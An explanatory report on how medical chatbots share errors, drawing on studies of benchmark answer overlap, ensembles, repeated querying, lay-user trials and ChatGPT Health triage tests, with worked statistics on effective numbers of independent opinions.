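Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer can quickly ask Gemini or Claude the same question. For some people this is the only second opinion they get. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes a West Health and Gallup survey suggesting that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a health provider because of something AI told them. Different companies train these chatbots, but largely on the same public text, so a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake.

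### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and his colleagues. They used two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

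Each Helm question has one right option and three wrong ones, so two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to 12.7%, and the real pairs agreed 42.3% of the time. The two results can be compared by dividing the agreement above chance by the most it could have been:

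(0.60 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.40 for Helm

(0.423 − 0.127) ÷ (1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.34 for Hugging Face

By this measure the leaderboards show similar amounts of excess agreement.

Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes. When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression by Kim's team predicts that they would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time, even if different companies made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim's team knew of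 no announced connection between them.

Accurate models may make the same errors because they have learned the same false information. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, every model that gives that answer is recorded as making the same error. These questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones.

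Shared errors also weaken tests in which one AI model marks another. When Kim's team used a model as a judge, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, GPT-4.1 marked the answers using marking schemes written by physicians, which should have reduced this problem. A company that asks a model to check health answers without such a scheme has less protection against shared errors.

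### How many opinions five chatbots are worth

The formula for the spread of errors among a chatbot's users also shows how much a patient gains by asking several chatbots. Suppose n equally accurate advisers each estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Dividing n by the same bracket as before gives m, the effective number of independent opinions:

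m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five chatbots with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Adding more chatbots with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7. At ρ = 0.3, five chatbots are equivalent to about 2.3 independent opinions.

The 60% agreement on Helm is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the error correlation ρ describes whether they get the same questions wrong. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions but choose among the three wrong options at random, in which case ρ would be 1 and agreement only a third. If they failed independently but always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, ρ would be zero and agreement 100%.

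*CGBench* (2025) tested language models on clinical genetics. For 74.6% of the samples in one task, none of the models gave the right answer, but their wrong answers tended to be very different. Someone who consulted several models would rarely have found the right answer but would often have noticed that they disagreed.

A patient is most at risk when two chatbots give the same wrong answer, because the second then seems to confirm the first. If each is wrong with probability p, and they choose the same wrong answer in a share a of the cases where both are wrong, the chance of false confirmation is

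[p² + ρp(1 − p)] × a

If each chatbot is wrong 10% of the time (p = 0.1), their errors have a correlation of 0.3 (ρ), and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong (a = 0.6), then both give the same wrong answer about 2.2% of the time. If their errors were independent and each picked among three wrong options at random, the rate would be 0.3%. Even at the higher rate, a patient who got a wrong answer from the first chatbot would get the same answer from the second less than a quarter of the time.

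### How much agreement to expect

Kim's baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of a well-written exam. Suppose that 75% of wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Two models that independently got the question wrong would then choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the Helm figure.

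Jo and colleagues allowed for this by giving each answer option its own level of difficulty. They then looked for patterns that difficulty could not explain. The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters, which seemed to match who had built the models and which family they came from, and did not reflect their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. The team concluded that some monoculture exists there. The results for Helm were unclear. A single ability score described its models well, which is to be expected both if they made mistakes independently and if they were all too similar for the data to reveal what they share.

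More data of the same kind might not settle the dispute. Jo's team proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent errors. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand how much agreement they would expect from independent errors, then check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all failed the same person. Rewording the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

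### Five chatbots and 50 misleading questions

The best-known medical comparison put the same 50 questions to each of five chatbots, though it is often described as a test of 250 questions. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, and his colleagues ran it in February 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and were worded to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Half of the answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm, and a fifth of all answers were highly problematic.

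*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, which runs on Llama.

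These totals give little information about whether the chatbots failed on the same questions. Grok gave 29 problematic answers and ChatGPT gave 26, so both could have failed on anywhere from 5 to 26 of the same questions. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be about 15. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells, which suggests some overlap, but only the results for each question could show how much.

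### Four chatbots and 222 patients' questions

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports which questions all four chatbots it tested answered poorly. Late in 2024, the researchers put 222 questions to the chatbots through their public websites. The questions were short and typical of what people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians rated each answer acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. They rated 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as problematic, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama 3.1.

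The table compares the results with what these four rates would produce if the chatbots failed independently.

| Ratings of the four answers to a question | Questions expected if failures were independent | Actual number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All acceptable | 49 | 80 |
| Some acceptable, some problematic | 171 | 133 |
| All problematic | 1.8 | 9 |

All four chatbots failed together five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. This ratio, the measure H of outcome homogenisation, is about the same as for the three companies' systems that recognised spoken commands. The correlations between pairs of chatbots ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. At a typical correlation of 0.32, four chatbots give about as much information as two independent opinions.

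A second chatbot would still have helped in many cases. The rates and the range of correlations imply that when GPT-4o's answer was problematic, Claude's was too about 37% to 45% of the time. That is roughly double Claude's overall rate of 22%, but Claude still usually gave an acceptable answer when GPT-4o did not. On 133 of the 222 questions, someone who asked all four chatbots would have received both good and bad answers.

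The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the same physician rated all four answers to a question, and a strict physician would rate more of them as problematic. Suppose strict raters judged half of the questions and found 45% of answers problematic, while lenient raters judged the other half and found 15% problematic. The correlation would then be about 0.11 even if the chatbots failed independently. Differences between raters could explain part of the overlap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

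Two problematic answers to the same question sometimes contained different mistakes. One chatbot might recommend something dangerous while another left out a warning. But some errors recurred. Several chatbots suggested giving water to babies, which can be fatal in young infants. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" The likely causes of bleeding depend on the stage of pregnancy, which was not given in the question.

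The most common error was failing to ask the patient for information the answer depended on. Comparing chatbots does little to reveal this error. A patient can see that two answers contradict each other, but she may not notice that neither chatbot asked how many weeks pregnant she was.

### When three models vote

Combining several models can in theory correct errors that the models do not share. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), the correct diagnosis was among the top five on 59.0% of single models' lists of possible diagnoses, 69.1% of lists merged from two models, 75.3% from three and 78.0% from four. However, 59.0% was the average for single models, and the gain would be smaller for a patient who would otherwise have used the best one.

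In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 open models, which anyone can download, on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. They also built four ensembles, in which three models voted on each answer, and found no consistent advantage over the best member of each. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions. If three models with the average accuracy of the 34 made their errors independently, all three would be wrong on only about 1.9% of the questions, and they would seldom pick the same wrong option.

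| Members of the ensemble | Accuracy of the vote | All three chose the same wrong option | Share of the vote's errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized models from three developers | 86.5% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Large models from three developers | 85.5% | 7.0% | 48% |
| Three sizes of one developer's model | 80.0% | 7.5% | 38% |

The large models came from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, yet nearly half of their ensemble's errors were unanimous. This fits Kim's finding that models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes. The differences between the ensembles are uncertain, though, because 7.0% of 200 questions is only 14.

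The failures were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that a radiologist had labelled as likely to cause serious harm or delay. All 34 got one question wrong. Asking eight of the models each question repeatedly and taking each model's most common answer raised their average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0%.

Giving every model the same reference material can make their errors more alike. When Wind's team supplied passages from the radiology website Radiopaedia, the accuracy of the ensemble of large models rose from 85.5% to 87.0%. But the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer also rose, from 7.0% to 9.0%, so about two-thirds of the remaining errors were unanimous. Across all four ensembles, this share rose less, from 5.9% to 6.5%. Accuracy improved much more when the models received explanations that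 clinicians had written to support the correct answer, with the average across the 34 models rising from 73.5% to 94.1%. Such explanations would not be reliably available to a chatbot, because the clinicians already knew the answers when they wrote them.

Chatbots that search the web can pick up the same falsehood from the same pages. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put fake studies of it online, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, chatbots were telling users about the condition as if it were real. But chatbots differ in how easily they accept false information. In a later study of invented medical claims, the most reliable chatbot accepted just over 10% of the claims, and the least reliable accepted more than half.

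### Newer models

The chatbots that Tiller and Draelos tested are now out of date, and their successors make fewer serious errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined how 17 newer models reasoned through clinical cases and found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations. None of these errors could have directly harmed a patient. The rate was 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5, and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The most common errors included settling on a diagnosis too early and holding on to a first impression, which doctors also do.

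*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, another 2026 study, compared 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots and found clear differences. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. On these questions, someone who doubted Copilot would have benefited from asking ChatGPT.

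Some faults persist in several chatbots. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that both ChatGPT and DeepSeek still invented references about the skin condition. Depending on the question, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to make the same error.

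Chatbots' errors can overlap more when diagnoses are difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes a 2025 test of 21 models, using 29 cases based on a medical reference book. The models did well with complete information, but were wrong about 80% of the time when they had only a patient's first few details. If two models are each wrong in 80% of cases, they must both be wrong in at least 60% of them, however different their training.

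As models improve, their shared errors also become harder to study. If two models are each wrong 1.7% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 3,500 cases. A test with a few hundred questions could not distinguish that rate from one several times higher. The higher rate would still be small, but it could matter because hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health each week.

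### Whether AI errors have spread to human forecasters

Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this adoption on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

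The figure of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecast a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

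(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two people guessing at random would thus appear almost as correlated as the three models. This calculation shows that a high correlation can arise without shared beliefs. It does not show that the errors of Spiro's models were independent, because those models did better than random guessing.

Spiro then studied 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasters' combined estimates moved towards the models' later predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, an AI forecast 10 percentage points above the human one was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points in the human forecast. The 95% confidence interval was −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the real effect could have been zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

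The human forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because their combined forecasts were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. A patient with an unfamiliar symptom has no such advantage over a chatbot and may be more willing to believe it.

### Doctors and chatbots together

A doctor may give a better second opinion than another chatbot, even if the doctor is no more accurate, because people and models tend to fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that exhausted doctors report more major errors and that doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A model doesn't get tired, but its answer can change when someone presents the same facts in a different order. If the error correlation between a doctor and a chatbot were 0.1, asking both would be equivalent to getting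 about 1.8 independent opinions, compared with about 1.5 for two chatbots with a correlation of 0.32.

The actual correlation between doctors' and chatbots' errors could be higher, because models learn from text that doctors wrote and may pick up their habits. For example, both can fix on a first impression. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that shared habits do not prove that doctors and models fail on the same patients, so hospitals need to test both on the same cases. Doctors' errors are not fully independent of one another either. In the earlier study of skin photographs, the two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the two AI models' did.

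*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) concluded that groups combining people and AI were the most accurate at diagnosing written cases. This would be expected if people and AI correct some of each other's mistakes. But a written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms to mention.

Doctors can also adopt a model's mistakes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists made a diagnosis and then saw advice from an AI system. Individual doctors corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses but sometimes abandoned correct ones. Every specialist benefited overall, and the gains were largest for extremely rare diseases, where the doctors were least accurate on their own.

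The benefit of AI advice depends on how often a doctor starts out wrong. If a doctor is wrong in 40 cases out of 100 and the advice corrects 40% of them, the doctor gains 16 correct diagnoses, so the advice would do harm overall only if it overturned more than 16 of the 60 correct ones. If the doctor is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, the same rate of correction gains two diagnoses, and losing three of the 95 correct ones would outweigh that gain. A patient with a common complaint may therefore get a more useful second opinion from a doctor who reaches a diagnosis before hearing what the chatbot said.

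## How uniform one chatbot's medical advice is

Many people ask one chatbot and get no second opinion, but two people with the same problem may still get different advice, because the model's replies are partly random and people describe their problems differently. The more the advice varies for these reasons, the lower the error correlation ρ among the chatbot's users. Tests that repeatedly give a model the same full description find very little variation. Advice varies much more, and is often worse, when ordinary people describe a problem in their own words.

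### Fifty dilemmas with two defensible answers

Suppose a patient in a psychiatric emergency wants to go home. The doctor must either discharge her or hold her against her will, which may keep her safe. Doctors who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about what to do.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test made up of 50 dilemmas of this kind in fields such as intensive care, organ transplants and genetics. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of 110 drafts and edited about half of those they kept. Each case offers two recommendations that conflict on at least two of four values from medical ethics, so neither is better on all the values at stake. The four values are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence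 (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly).

The team put each case to 12 models ten times, telling them to answer as an experienced physician. Twenty-five US physicians also answered each case once. To measure how divided the answers were, the team used entropy. If a share p of the answers favours one option, then

Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With a 50–50 split, each half of the formula equals 0.5, so the entropy is 1, its maximum. It falls to 0 with a 100–0 split, where there is no disagreement.

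| How the answers split | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 22 to 3 | 0.53 |
| 18 to 7 | 0.86 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 |

Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases (a median entropy of zero). Six of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so on at least three-quarters. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to an 18-to-7 split between the two options. On 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

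The models were as consistent on the cases that most divided the physicians as on the others. A patient reading their answers would usually see the values on both sides discussed, but the recommendation was almost always the same.

A model that gives the same answer ten times in a row may still sometimes give a different one. If it chooses between two recommendations and gives the second 5% of the time, about 60% of ten-question tests will produce only the first (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a million people asked it, about 50,000 would get the less common recommendation.

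The study also compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 people. One physician who faced the same case ten times might be just as consistent, so the result does not show that models are more rigid than individual doctors. But advice can become more uniform when one model replaces many doctors. If 1,000 patients face the typical dilemma and each sees a different doctor with views like the panel's, about 720 will hear one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all ask the same consistent model, they will all hear the same recommendation.

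### Different models, but one model per patient

The models differed a good deal from one another. To compare their priorities, Chandak and colleagues gave each option a score of +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference Δ for each value. The team then looked for the four weights w that best explained a model's choices across all 50 cases:

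log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = w_AΔ_A + w_BΔ_B + w_NΔ_N + w_JΔ_J

Here p is the fraction of answers that chose the first option, and the letters stand for the four values. The team converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. A model that consistently chooses what the patient wants, even when that conflicts with other values, gets a high percentage for autonomy.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the physicians' range, meaning they were no further from the panel's combined profile than 95% of the individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the panel.

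On a scale where 0 means identical priorities, two models differed by 0.100 on average and two physicians by 0.114. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the test showed no sign that the models' values were more uniform than the physicians', although with so few models it could have missed a moderate difference. This doesn't contradict the evidence that chatbots often share factual mistakes, because these dilemmas have no single right answer.

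If the 12 models had equal numbers of users, the advice across the population would be quite mixed, but each patient would still hear only one view and might not realise that another chatbot would have recommended the opposite. On a case that split the physician panel 18 to 7, two physicians chosen at random from it would disagree 42% of the time, so a second opinion would often show the patient that they had a real choice. Asking the same model again would rarely do so. In practice, most people who use AI for health use ChatGPT.

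Variety between doctors is not always good for patients, though. Chandak's team cites research which found that physicians' beliefs explain more of the regional variation in US health spending than patients' preferences do. A patient's treatment can therefore depend on which doctor she sees, when she would gain more from advice that changes with her own wishes. The models' recommendations changed 23% of the time when the team reversed the ethical content of the cases, compared with 3% when it asked again without changing them.

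### Forced choices, fixed wording and disputed labels

Requiring the models to choose one of two options could have made them look more decisive than they are, so the team removed that instruction and retested ten models. About 99% of the answers still recommended one of the options, and the median entropy stayed at zero for all ten models. But the prompt still listed both options, and the cases made it hard to postpone the decision. In real use, a patient might ask for another week, or a chatbot might suggest a compromise that neither option allows.

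Identical wording alone explains little of the consistency. When the team reworded the sentences that expressed the patient's values, three models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, even when every word in those sentences was different. However, the reworded cases still presented every relevant fact in a clear order, which a worried patient's message may not do.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mainly from US academic medical centres, and all the cases were in English. A panel with more doctors from rural areas or other countries might disagree more or less than this one did.

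The value labels are the weakest part of the study. Eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, and rarely about whether it promoted or violated the value. The models closest to and furthest from the physicians were the same under the new labels, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two ranked all four values in the same order. The finding that GPT 5.2's choices differed from the panel's is therefore fairly secure, but the finding that it gave little weight to autonomy is less so. The entropy results do not depend on the labels.

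### When people describe the problem themselves

VALUEPRISM gave the models complete cases written by experts, whereas in the Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ordinary people decided what to tell the chatbot. The 1,298 British participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

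| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one and were better at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, largely because people had left out important facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, many people failed to pick it out. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were relevant.

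In one example, two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A sudden start is an important warning sign, so the model was reacting to a meaningful difference in wording. But the other message was already worrying, since a bad headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began.

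The trial also shows that much of the variation came from people. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, the ten attempts at a scenario were either all correct or all incorrect in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real participants' results varied far more. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how accurate and uniform its advice is.

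Varied descriptions lower the correlation between users' errors, but they do not make the errors rarer. Suppose a chatbot sends people with a headache to hospital if they mention that it came on suddenly, and otherwise tells them to rest. If 60% of people with a brain haemorrhage mention the sudden onset, the other 40% get dangerous advice. People choose their words independently, so these errors do not arrive in a sudden wave that would draw attention to the problem. But they all have the same cause, and training the model to ask whether the headache came on suddenly could prevent most of them.

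### Hopeful questions and uncertain tones

Phrasing can also change the answer, even when people leave out no facts. Wallace (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave models pairs of medical questions that differed only in phrasing, such as whether they were positive or negative. The models received the same expert-selected documents for both questions in a pair, but sometimes reached different conclusions about the evidence.

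*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found similar effects in advice about where to seek care. After researchers rewrote a message about stomach pain in a more uncertain tone, a model recommended more care than the patient needed. A similar rewrite of a message about a week of painful swallowing had the opposite effect. In both cases most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite.

Such differences may not be random across users. Many people who ask about a treatment hope it works and may phrase their questions accordingly. If hopeful wording makes a model too positive about a useless treatment, the people most eager to try it will tend to get the same wrong answer. Neither study measured how often real users choose each phrasing, so the size of this effect is unknown.

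### Chatbots that ask questions first

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that helps little if the user leaves out the key symptom. Two later trials at Google tested whether a chatbot could get better information by leading the conversation.

The larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described symptoms they actually had. One chatbot let the user lead, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The team compared these lists with diagnoses that participants had received from a health professional. The two chatbots that asked standard medical questions included the right diagnosis in their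 top five 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions. On average, the four were 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

One of the standard questions was about when and how the symptom began, the detail missing from the second headache message. A chatbot that asks everyone this question gets similar information from people who would otherwise describe the same illness differently. This should make its advice more accurate and more uniform.

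The comparison covers only participants who reported a diagnosis, and it does not show whether anyone chose the right level of care. Google was also testing its own product.

The second trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), involved 802 US adults who used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot with a structured way of working, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians and participants both rated the structured version higher, but participants did not reliably like the conversations that clinicians rated highly. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether a consultation was good.

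### Repeated errors in ChatGPT Health

A chatbot's wrong answer may be a random slip or a mistake it makes nearly every time someone sends much the same message. Asking again may reveal a random slip, but a consistent mistake will usually recur.

A study published in February 2026 makes it possible to tell them apart. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service within days of its launch in January. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and measurements. They sent each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within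 weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

In the headline result, ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The team later added four emergencies with more obvious symptoms. The table shows how often it recommended less than emergency care.

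| Emergency | With test results and measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

If the errors in the first two conditions had been random, each group of 16 would have contained about eight errors, and the chance of a particular group having none would have been about one in 100,000. ChatGPT Health made nearly the same mistake every time for asthma and almost none elsewhere. Only the ketoacidosis case with test results produced a real mixture of right and wrong answers.

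These counts also give a rough value for ρ among people who describe the same emergency. Across the 12 written versions of the six emergencies, the average error rate is 17.2%, and the variance of the error rates is 0.107. As with the search results, dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives

ρ = 0.107 ÷ (0.172 × 0.828) ≈ 0.75

This figure is much higher than the estimate of 0.18 for people who searched for a treatment. But it measures the chatbot's answers before anyone acts on them, and it depends heavily on which six emergencies the team chose.

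ChatGPT Health repeatedly made the opposite error in mild cases. When people who could safely stay at home gave only their symptoms and history, it told them to see a doctor in 61 of 64 responses. When they also gave test results and measurements, the number fell to 22 of 64.

Results were similar for a banner directing people to a crisis line. The team tested 14 versions of scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts, again 16 times each. The banner never appeared for ten versions, always for two and sometimes for the other two. In one scenario, it appeared every time the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal test results.

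One of the study's reviewers pointed out that the 960 tests were not really separate, because changing the patient's details hardly affected the model's answers. This makes the overall error rate less certain, but it is good evidence that the model's advice is uniform. The details mattered more when two levels of care were both acceptable. In those cases, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%.

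### Asking the same model again

If a model's errors were random, taking its most common answer over several attempts would remove many of them, as a majority vote does with independent advisers.

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases that people had posted online, putting each case to each model ten times. Using the most common of the ten answers lowered average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so the models must have repeated most of their errors.

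The errors also tended to go in the same direction. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which works through a problem before replying, gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and 216 of them recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers to each case therefore raised the 22 models' average accuracy by four points. This rule would be risky in a real service, because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies.

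The amount of random variation depended on the model. On every case, GPT-4.5 was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. A small reasoning model, o4-mini-high, gave both right and wrong answers on 20 of the 45 cases, so asking it again would more often have revealed a mistake.

More recent chatbots are also fairly consistent. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

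| Chatbot | Acceptable answers in the first round | Consistent across both rounds | Too little urgency in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 89.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 84.7% | 22% |

ChatGPT, the most accurate chatbot, was also the most consistent. It gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round, but its responses to only nine questions were inconsistent between rounds. If a consistent response is one that stayed acceptable or stayed unacceptable, ChatGPT repeated at least half of its 18 mistakes when the researchers asked again.

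### When the same advice gets a different score

The test itself may partly explain some of ChatGPT Health's repeated errors. According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The study's prompt required the model to choose a single letter for the level of care, even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the study's cases. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When the team rewrote the same facts as a patient's message, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to reply with a single letter.

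The models' free-text answers were less alarming than they appear from the 50% failure rate. Every answer counted as a failure recommended getting medical help the same day, and many also explained when to go straight to the emergency department. The scoring system put this advice in the same category as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The six models still scored poorly on the asthma case without measurements in every format. They recommended emergency care in only four of 12 attempts with the original prompt, and never with free answers. Models from three companies appear to share this error, though some of the repeated errors may be disagreements with the answer key. The physician who checked a sample of the answers did not think that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for this patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

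People can also act differently on the same advice. About 60% of the free answers made how urgently to seek care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to measure their blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. If thousands of people received that plan, some would go to the emergency department and others would see a doctor elsewhere.

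## Updates that change health answers for every user at once

A chatbot that gives everyone the same advice about an asthma attack can change that advice for everyone the following week. The company can switch users to a new model, or keep the model's name but train it further or rewrite its standing instructions. A change to a web page that the chatbot reads may also alter its answers, without any action by the company.

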